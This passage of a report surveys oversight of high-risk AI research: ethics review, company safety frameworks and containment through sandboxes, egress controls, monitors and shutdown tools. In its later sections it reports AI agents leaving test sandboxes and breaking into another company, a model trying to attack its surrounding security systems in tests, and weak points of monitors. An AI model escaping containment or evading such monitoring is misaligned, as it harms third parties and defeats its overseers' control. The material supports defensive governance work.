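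The panel's written comments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or politeness. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This supports the case for outside readers, since most of these teams had just tried to think of everything that could go wrong.

The survey can't show that the review made any project safer. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand or compare the projects with similar ones that had no review. They also note that a few people applied to the programme because of the review, so the sample may lean towards people who already cared. Researchers on a third of the surveyed projects did not answer. Those who hope for another grant may be reluctant to criticise the process, even to an independent interviewer. Researchers can also truthfully report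 that the review influenced their design when they only added a paragraph.

### How much of a dangerous project would Stanford's review catch?

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required a one-page ESR statement with each proposal, due on 18 August 2026. It offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. By late 2024, the ESR panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding.

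Stanford HAI reported that 80% of its projects raised a risk of bias, 61% a risk of deliberate misuse, and 34% a risk of harm from errors or malfunctions. The panel would therefore very likely ask the flaw-finding team who might misuse the agent, and it might persuade them to keep the weights private.

It is less clear that the panel would ask whether the agent could get out of its test network. In the first year, the nearest category was "tool or user error", which the panel raised in four of the 35 seed projects. The first panel's listed interests ranged from medical ethics to robotics but did not include computer security. In 2020, people did not have to plan for agents that run code for hours, but a panel that reviews such agents now would need someone who knows how to isolate them.

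Another weakness is that the panel reviews only a plan. Bernstein and colleagues hoped to revisit each ESR statement through annual grant reports. The 2026 seed grants last one year and require a final report 30 days after the project ends. A team that learned in March that its agent was far more capable than expected might therefore not be scheduled to report this until the following winter. The biology policy described earlier deals with this problem by requiring the PI to halt work and report, and Stanford could attach a similar condition to its grants.

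Researchers can also avoid the review by using other funding. Bernstein and colleagues reasonably point to this option in response to concerns about academic freedom, but it means the review doesn't apply to projects that don't need the grant, such as a student's work on a downloaded model. Federal funders could close much of this gap for larger projects. Stanford HAI suggested that the National Science Foundation, which already asks applicants how their work might benefit society, should also ask how it might cause harm.

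Researchers were fairly comfortable with giving the panel more power. No survey respondent disagreed more than slightly that it should be able to reject proposals, and 11 of the 16 interviewees supported this to some degree for especially problematic proposals. Some engineers worried that panels would block research on important questions because of speculative harms. A medical researcher objected that an IRB gets into trouble if it approves studies that turn out to be harmful, whereas the ESR would not, so it wasn't clear how much authority the ESR should have.

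### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich committee reviewed an AI experiment on people and saw that it was a problem, but could not stop it.

The researchers wanted to test whether a language model could change people's minds in a real online discussion. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the request for review in April 2024.

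A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee had warned the study would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that the committee's assessments were not legally binding.

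The researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users or moderators. Over four months they posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder. The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports their finding that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the moderators said the false identities also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

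The researchers said that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their argument about disclosure has some merit, because people may well argue differently if they know they're arguing with a machine. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. That method can't show whether strangers change their minds in a live argument, so the Zurich team would have had to accept a weaker result or recruit volunteers.

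Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It said that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the project produced important insights and the risks were minimal. The researchers later chose not to publish.

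A day after its first report, Retraction Watch confirmed that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations and that the university's ethics committees would adopt a stricter review process. The faculty's committee said it intended to coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. Such coordination would probably have stopped this study, since the moderators would have refused.

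The Zurich committee had enough information and competence to identify the main problem a year before the public did, but it lacked the authority to enforce its advice. It also seems to have had no reliable way of learning whether the researchers had taken that advice. Unpaid moderators of an internet forum eventually found out and raised the alarm. A more thorough review only helps with future studies if researchers have to follow its conclusions.

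### Do IRBs protect people?

American IRBs have binding power over the research they cover, so they should be better placed than the Zurich committee, but there is little evidence on how well they use that power. In January 2023, more than 40 years after the Belmont Report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the agencies overseeing IRBs examine ways to measure the boards' effectiveness.

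Ethics boards are hard to evaluate, partly because the harms they prevent leave no record. Approvals and review times are easy to count, but a board that approved everything without scrutiny would do very well on both measures. It is hard even to establish how much research undergoes ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis of studies using Reddit data, in which only 13.9% mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Some of the others may have been reviewed without mentioning it, and many probably did not need review because they involved only reading public posts.

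A committee for AI experiments could avoid some of this uncertainty, because computers can record what an agent does. If a team promised to keep its agent off outside networks, the committee could check this by requesting the network logs.

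## How do AI companies supervise their own high-risk projects?

Several large AI companies have written rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, for what to do when a system turns out to be dangerously capable. University committees mostly don't address this problem. Under the frameworks, a company must have certain safeguards in place before it develops or releases a model with specific dangerous abilities. The company itself writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the rules.

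### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI chose them because it thinks they could plausibly lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

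OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each kind of ability and requires stronger safeguards at each. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The flaw-finding agent from the earlier sections might reach this level just by doing its intended task well. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

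Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. The testers use a version that almost never refuses requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer look, for example by outside experts.

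If the model is rated High, OpenAI must secure it during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before deploying it internally on a large scale. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, with evidence that they work and an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends going ahead, testing the safeguards further or adding more.

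OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve, its rule is to "halt further development".

The framework is much vaguer about how good the safeguards have to be. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI describes its lists of possible safeguards as illustrative. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the 2025 version for its clearer structure and for covering misbehaviour during internal deployment. It objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

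### Who can say no?

The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind entries come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the researchers graded.

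| | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | No standing advisory committee; the company asks for feedback on its leaders' conclusions | No management risk committee in the framework |
| Who decides? | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Some rules for go/no-go decisions, but no dedicated risk officer |
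| Who can overrule? | The board | Possibly the officer, who approves relevant training and deployment decisions | Little or nothing on how to escalate a problem |
| What do the board and others see? | A board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports; staff can request summaries | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff get evaluation results, in some cases as summaries | The company "aims" to tell governments about some dangerous models; no commitment to publish results |

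(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from Anthropic's ordinary shareholders that elects some of its directors.)

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the information and probably the competence to judge a model, but it has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster", so leaders can decide without it. This is sensible when a sudden danger needs a decision the same day, but it would also let a CEO release a model before the group had finished reviewing it.

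OpenAI's board can reverse the CEO's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. To step in before a release, the directors have to know about a disputed decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board when the CEO has rejected the group's advice. The directors therefore depend on the people they oversee for this information.

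OpenAI has since extended its reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says that a model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another to move to external deployment. This improves coverage. However, the post says that the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing every deployment in scope. The difference may just be loose wording in a blog post.

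Outsiders can't easily tell who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's response that the team still exists.

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them. This matters because an officer who has approved a training run has a motive to believe it was safe.

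### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. It announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. According to the document, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the right approach because tests can easily miss something a model is able to do.

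OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in some training after a separate security incident in July. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

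On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had put at this level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also turned unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system into working attacks.

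In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra still failed to refuse about one trick request in twelve, so OpenAI was also relying on other protections, such as software that looks for misuse.

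OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with protections that the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses more advanced cybersecurity tasks, and at first only a group of testers could use Astra for them. OpenAI planned to give this access to more people working on defence.

OpenAI made every decision in this sequence itself. It chose the tests, interpreted the results, decided what to pause and when to restart, set the safeguards a Critical model needs, and judged that Astra had them. In its 7 August post, it promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities, but they had no vote on its release. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a review by the board, though both may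 well have happened.

It's hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In the 2025 text, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August, when Astra might already have reached it, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard, but gives example safeguards only for the High level. During August, OpenAI stopped some work and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could reasonably argue that it specified the Critical standard that month and then met it. Even so, OpenAI was setting the standard while it had a valuable model that would need to meet it.

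The framework still seems to have made a difference. OpenAI looked for the danger before releasing the model, told the public within a day of concluding that the danger might exist, delayed the release, and restricted who could use the model's most dangerous abilities.

### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies have internal auditors, who check the work of the people overseeing risk. Schuett (2023) argues in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that leading AI companies should have them too. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He draws on the three lines model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk within an organisation.

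The first line consists of the people who do the work, such as the researchers who train a model, and their managers. The second line manages risk by setting rules, assessing dangers and challenging the first line. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether risk management works, and they report to the board instead of the executives.

Schuett uses "internal audit" narrowly, to mean a permanent team under a chief audit executive, who reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Senior managers can't interfere with the team's work.

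The board needs such a team because many directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives. Schuett gives the example of a head of research who plays down the risks of a new model because releasing it would be good for their career. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. With Astra, auditors could have checked whether OpenAI had really stopped the work it said it had paused, and told the board directly if the CEO had gone ahead against the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

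*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what the auditors would examine. They could start with the models, checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what a model can really do and whether filters reliably block harmful outputs. This gives the most direct evidence, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay releases. The results also go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

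Auditors could also examine the systems around a model, checking who can log in, how the company protects the weights, what the logs record and how staff respond to an incident. Experienced computer security auditors already have most of the skills for this. A governance audit would examine whether the board and safety committees do their jobs, whether staff can get a concern to the right person, and who can override a decision not to release a model. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to be the cheapest and their results to last longest. They are also the kind that would address the doubts about OpenAI's advisory group.

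An AI company could release three major models between annual audits, based on an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues that one appears about every 110 days. They suggest checking different things at different intervals. Auditors who can examine code and internal systems can give better assurance, but they are also additional people who might leak something. Gomez and colleagues would prefer to have a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each of them sees.

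Schuett acknowledges that the internal audit he proposes costs money, slows things down, and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find problems. He also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he describes. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that these companies should have an internal audit team, but that shows only that the idea is popular.

### Which companies have internal auditors?

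In 2023, Schuett found that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA all seemed to have internal audit teams, as most public companies do, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not seem to. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so its auditors could presumably examine the laboratory. But auditors who check a company's accounts and ordinary business risks may not check how it handles dangerous models.

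Stelling and colleagues graded 12 AI companies' frameworks, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each got 25% for committing to some form of independent review.

OpenAI's governance document, which is newer, mentions "legal and compliance reviews" to check that the company follows the framework, an assessment of the framework at least once a year, and outside audits of the company's security. It doesn't mention an internal audit team. Lawyers and compliance staff can do useful checks, but they belong to the second line unless they report to the board independently of the executives.

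According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can choose who does this. Gomez and colleagues also find little evidence that anyone currently provides independent assurance that AI companies comply with their own safety frameworks.

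### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four groups of criteria each count for a quarter of the overall score: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them (which the paper calls "treatment") and governance. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

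| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
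| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high, and industries like aviation had decades to develop their practices. But a framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most of these companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors, especially on governance.

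All 12 companies had some gaps in common. None had a proper process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already thought of. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The companies also had few safeguards against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. The median score for measures to show that a model was safe in this respect was 6%.

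The grading has limitations, most of which the paper acknowledges. It measures what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one with a vague document. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A supervisor can also score well without having much power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90% on the criterion for advisory committees, although the CEO can decide without it.

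The ranking is less reliable than the gaps. The paper discloses that SaferAI, where all the researchers worked, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because they focused on written commitments, while other graders also considered things such as published safety research.

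### Rules that a company can rewrite

A framework has to change as people learn more about the dangers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and the CEO or the CEO's delegate decides, as with other decisions. The CEO can therefore relax a rule that limits the CEO's own actions, unless the board objects.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, scored above the draft's threshold on cybersecurity tests. When a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. OpenAI now promises to publish its reasons for important changes to its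 governance document within 30 days, which should make those changes easier to judge.

The most important revision since the grading came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had noted this commitment in the earlier version, which scored highest of the 12 policies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

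A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses and its competitors don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. The careful company may also lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, and some of its influence on regulation. On this view, a pause helps only if others join in or the company is far enough ahead to keep its lead while it pauses.

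But almost any competitor can use the same argument. If each company's safeguards depend on what the others are doing, they can all become less careful while each truthfully says it is no worse than the rest. Stelling and colleagues make this objection to several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework has a stricter clause of this kind. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce this publicly, conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

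A pledge that applies only when a company has a clear lead also fails in a close race, when a firm rule made in advance would be most useful. Staff then have less time to test, executives have more reason to accept a doubtful result, and a pause puts the company at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest when judging whether its lead was big enough.

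## How are high-risk systems isolated while they are built and tested?

After a professor or a company approves a training run, engineers have to decide what the system can access while it runs. These choices matter most early on, when nobody yet knows how the model will behave. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it can't fully rely on a model in training to behave as intended, so it depends heavily on restricting what the model can access and do.

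Developers try to use several layers of protection so that a single mistake doesn't let the system out. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, before the incidents it reported in July.

### The layers and what each should stop

The innermost layer is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files the flaw-finding agent can open and which programs it can run. A mistaken command to delete everything would therefore delete only practice material. OpenAI adds virtual machines, software imitations of complete computers, to separate the agent from the physical machine, which may also be doing other people's work. However, sandboxes and virtual machines are themselves software, so an agent built to find software flaws might find flaws in them too.

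Egress control limits what the agent can send to or reach on outside networks. The safest starting point is to block everything and then allow individual connections. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and for cyber evaluations the company asks outside testers to allow only a connection to the model. OpenAI says it designed its network so that breaking into one job or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet.

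Agents that write or test software regularly need packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers normally download from public websites. A developer can keep internal copies instead, so the agent doesn't need to contact the public sites and staff can check the packages before the agent uses them. The server that holds the copies also needs protection, because the agent can reach it. OpenAI now recommends that developers try to break into every service a model could access during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

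Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, determine what the agent can do with the systems it reaches. Short-lived credentials with few permissions limit the damage if the agent misuses one or a thief steals it. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* requires agents other than personal assistants to have their own identity, separate from any person's, and credentials that change regularly. Every agent gets access only to what its task needs, and staff must be able to revoke its identity in a single action. Anthropic asks testers to keep the key for using the model outside the sandbox so the agent can't copy it.

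Logging and live monitoring are backups in case the other layers fail. Logs show afterwards what the agent did. OpenAI recommends write-once storage so that an agent can't alter the logs to hide its actions and an employee can't change them by accident. Live monitoring has to detect problems while there is still time to act. OpenAI first uses detectors to look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. These pass suspicious cases to AI reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and actions and can alert a person. Anthropic's monitor for test environments blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts someone.

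In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If an important boundary seemed to have failed, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In that hour, a hundred copies of an agent could take 36,000 actions at the pace assumed earlier for the professor's lab.

OpenAI also replayed the records of its July incident through the new monitors. The monitors would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into another company, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitors after that incident, so they ought to do well on it. A better test was a real breach in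 September, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes. A person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

Staff also need a way to shut the system down. OpenAI's Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built it into the systems that run its models, so it works even if a research team never wrote its own off switch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that work also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff should test a shutdown before they depend on it, as Stanford's framework requires. A shutdown stops only what runs on the developer's own computers, so it can't recall a message the agent has already sent or stop a program the agent has started elsewhere.

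The most drastic layer of isolation is an air gap, which physically disconnects the system from outside networks. It blocks an agent from escaping over the network and a remote thief from breaking in. It doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model's weights out on a drive, or protect machines on the agent's side of the gap from damage.

### Keeping a model in and keeping thieves out

Containment keeps a system from acting outside its limits, while weight security protects its weights from theft. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers theft under the heading "security" and harm that models cause on their own under "alignment".

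Some measures, such as blocking outbound traffic, make it harder both for an agent to reach the internet and for a thief to copy out the model's weights, which are very large files. But a developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. Anthropic says its internal security was not involved in its July incidents, because they happened in an outside tester's environment where someone had mistakenly left the internet connected.

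A university lab that starts from a downloaded model does not need to protect the original weights, which are public, but it still has to contain the agent. It also has to protect the new weights if training has made the agent much better at attacking computers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, sets out a well-known scale for protection against theft. Its five security levels are defined by the kind of attacker a developer could withstand. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report also identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one.

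A developer at security level 1 can stop amateurs. At level 3, it can stop cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. At level 5, it could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known. Levels 2 and 4 are for attackers of intermediate strength.

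Level 5 is still a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of the detailed requirements. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also sets out five similar levels for research know-how. Know-how is harder to secure than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give away a useful technique in a short conversation.

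### Why most sandboxes keep a connection

An agent that will browse the web has to practise browsing, and one that writes software needs software packages. Testing either on an empty computer wouldn't show much about what it could do in the real world. Gold reported for CNN in *What went wrong* that in July, OpenAI's test agents had very limited network access so that they could install software from an internal service. That connection was the weak point.

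Isolation also takes computing power, staff and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also says that securing its research environments delayed its most advanced research at great cost. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. A company worried about falling behind therefore has a reason to leave a connection open.

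Some tests may need live internet access. For those, Anthropic plans to work out with the outside tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

### Proposals for stricter separation

After the July incident, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that companies should sandbox their test models more aggressively. This might require engineers to fly to a data centre and plug into its network instead of working through the cloud. She also wanted companies to have a manual way to cut off a model's network access during risky tests.

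OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had strengthened containment for training and testing its most advanced models. The models now train without live internet access. Agents still get browsers and other tools, but they practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Stored pages presumably can't reproduce everything a live website does. OpenAI says it will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

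OpenAI describes network and cloud controls that cut off the whole cluster, but this doesn't appear to be an air gap. People can misconfigure such controls, as happened in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that a true air gap would require research teams to be at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the added security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET.

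Adler is probably right about everyday research. But sending six people to a data centre for a fortnight, for a short test of whether a new model can attack real networks, seems a small inconvenience compared with the harm of an agent breaking into a hospital.

### The same training run in a university and a company

If a university group and a company each prepare to train the flaw-finding agent from the same open-weight model, they need the same protections. University clusters vary widely, so the last column describes a common arrangement, in which many research groups share one large system.

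| What the run needs | Company with a security team | University group on a shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from other work | Virtual machines, on separate hardware if necessary | Often lighter sandboxes that share an operating system with other users' jobs |
| No outside connection | Security staff block traffic for the whole cluster | Other groups need downloads, and one group can't change the network for everybody |
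| Software packages | Engineers maintain internal copies | A student can download everything beforehand |
| Limited credentials | The agent has its own identity and few permissions | The agent may run under a student's account and reach whatever the student can |
| Live monitoring | Automated monitors, with staff on call | Cluster staff track computing use, but probably nobody watches the agent's actions overnight |
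| Shutdown | A central control that staff have tested | The student or cluster staff can cancel the job if they are awake |
| Protection of new weights | Few accounts can read them | Shared storage, which administrators and perhaps labmates can read |

At the company, security engineers can check most of this before managers approve the run. At the university, cluster staff manage accounts and updates for all users and the PI approves the run, so it may be nobody's job to check that this particular agent can't get out of its test environment.

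Stanford's framework probably wouldn't help. It covers AI systems that use administrative data, health information or other data that Stanford classes as high-risk. An agent that practises on flawed programs normally uses none of these, so the process would end at the first step, where the person deploying the system checks whether the framework applies. Low- and moderate-risk systems that it does cover can often go ahead once that person completes a checklist. Stanford also says the framework is not a policy or a mandate.

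A small university group has the advantage that it can load the model, the packages and the practice programs onto a single server, disconnect the server from the network and work in the same room. Adler's objection to air gaps hardly applies to four people in one building. The group would be limited to a model that fits on the server, and someone would have to control which drives go in and out. For this project, that is probably still better than running a stronger model on a cluster with hundreds of other users. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia has offered an open-source platform for keeping agents inside sandboxes, which might save a small group some work.

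### Checking the isolation before a run

Changing a single setting can make a correctly configured sandbox insecure, so testers need to check it repeatedly. Anthropic asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every cyber evaluation. The testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out. People should watch the attempt closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The model is instructed to stop and report if it gets out.

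Anthropic also asks testers to make sure the task is possible, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. Testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If they write "You do not have internet access" but someone has left a connection open, the model may mistake the real websites it finds for part of the exercise.

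OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its training environment continuously. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They found previously unknown flaws, including ways out of virtual machines, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defences. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect, and OpenAI was assessing its own defences.

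A check made before a training run can also become outdated, since RL may make the agent more capable during the run. OpenAI recommends repeating the attacks with versions of the model saved partway through training.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers' decisions about both development and deployment. A very short one for the flaw-finding agent might look like this:

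1. Claim: the agent will not affect any computer outside the test network.
2. Argument: the network has no outside connection, and if one opens by mistake, the monitors will notice and staff will stop the run before the agent does serious harm.
3. Evidence: that morning's configuration check, the results of the escape tests and a timed shutdown drill.

A reviewer can question every part of the team's case. For example, the team may have run the escape tests on a weaker version of the agent, or held the drill on a Tuesday afternoon even though the run will continue all weekend. The team has to make the case again if it later gives the agent a new tool.

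On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it, but don't apply to internal or external deployment.

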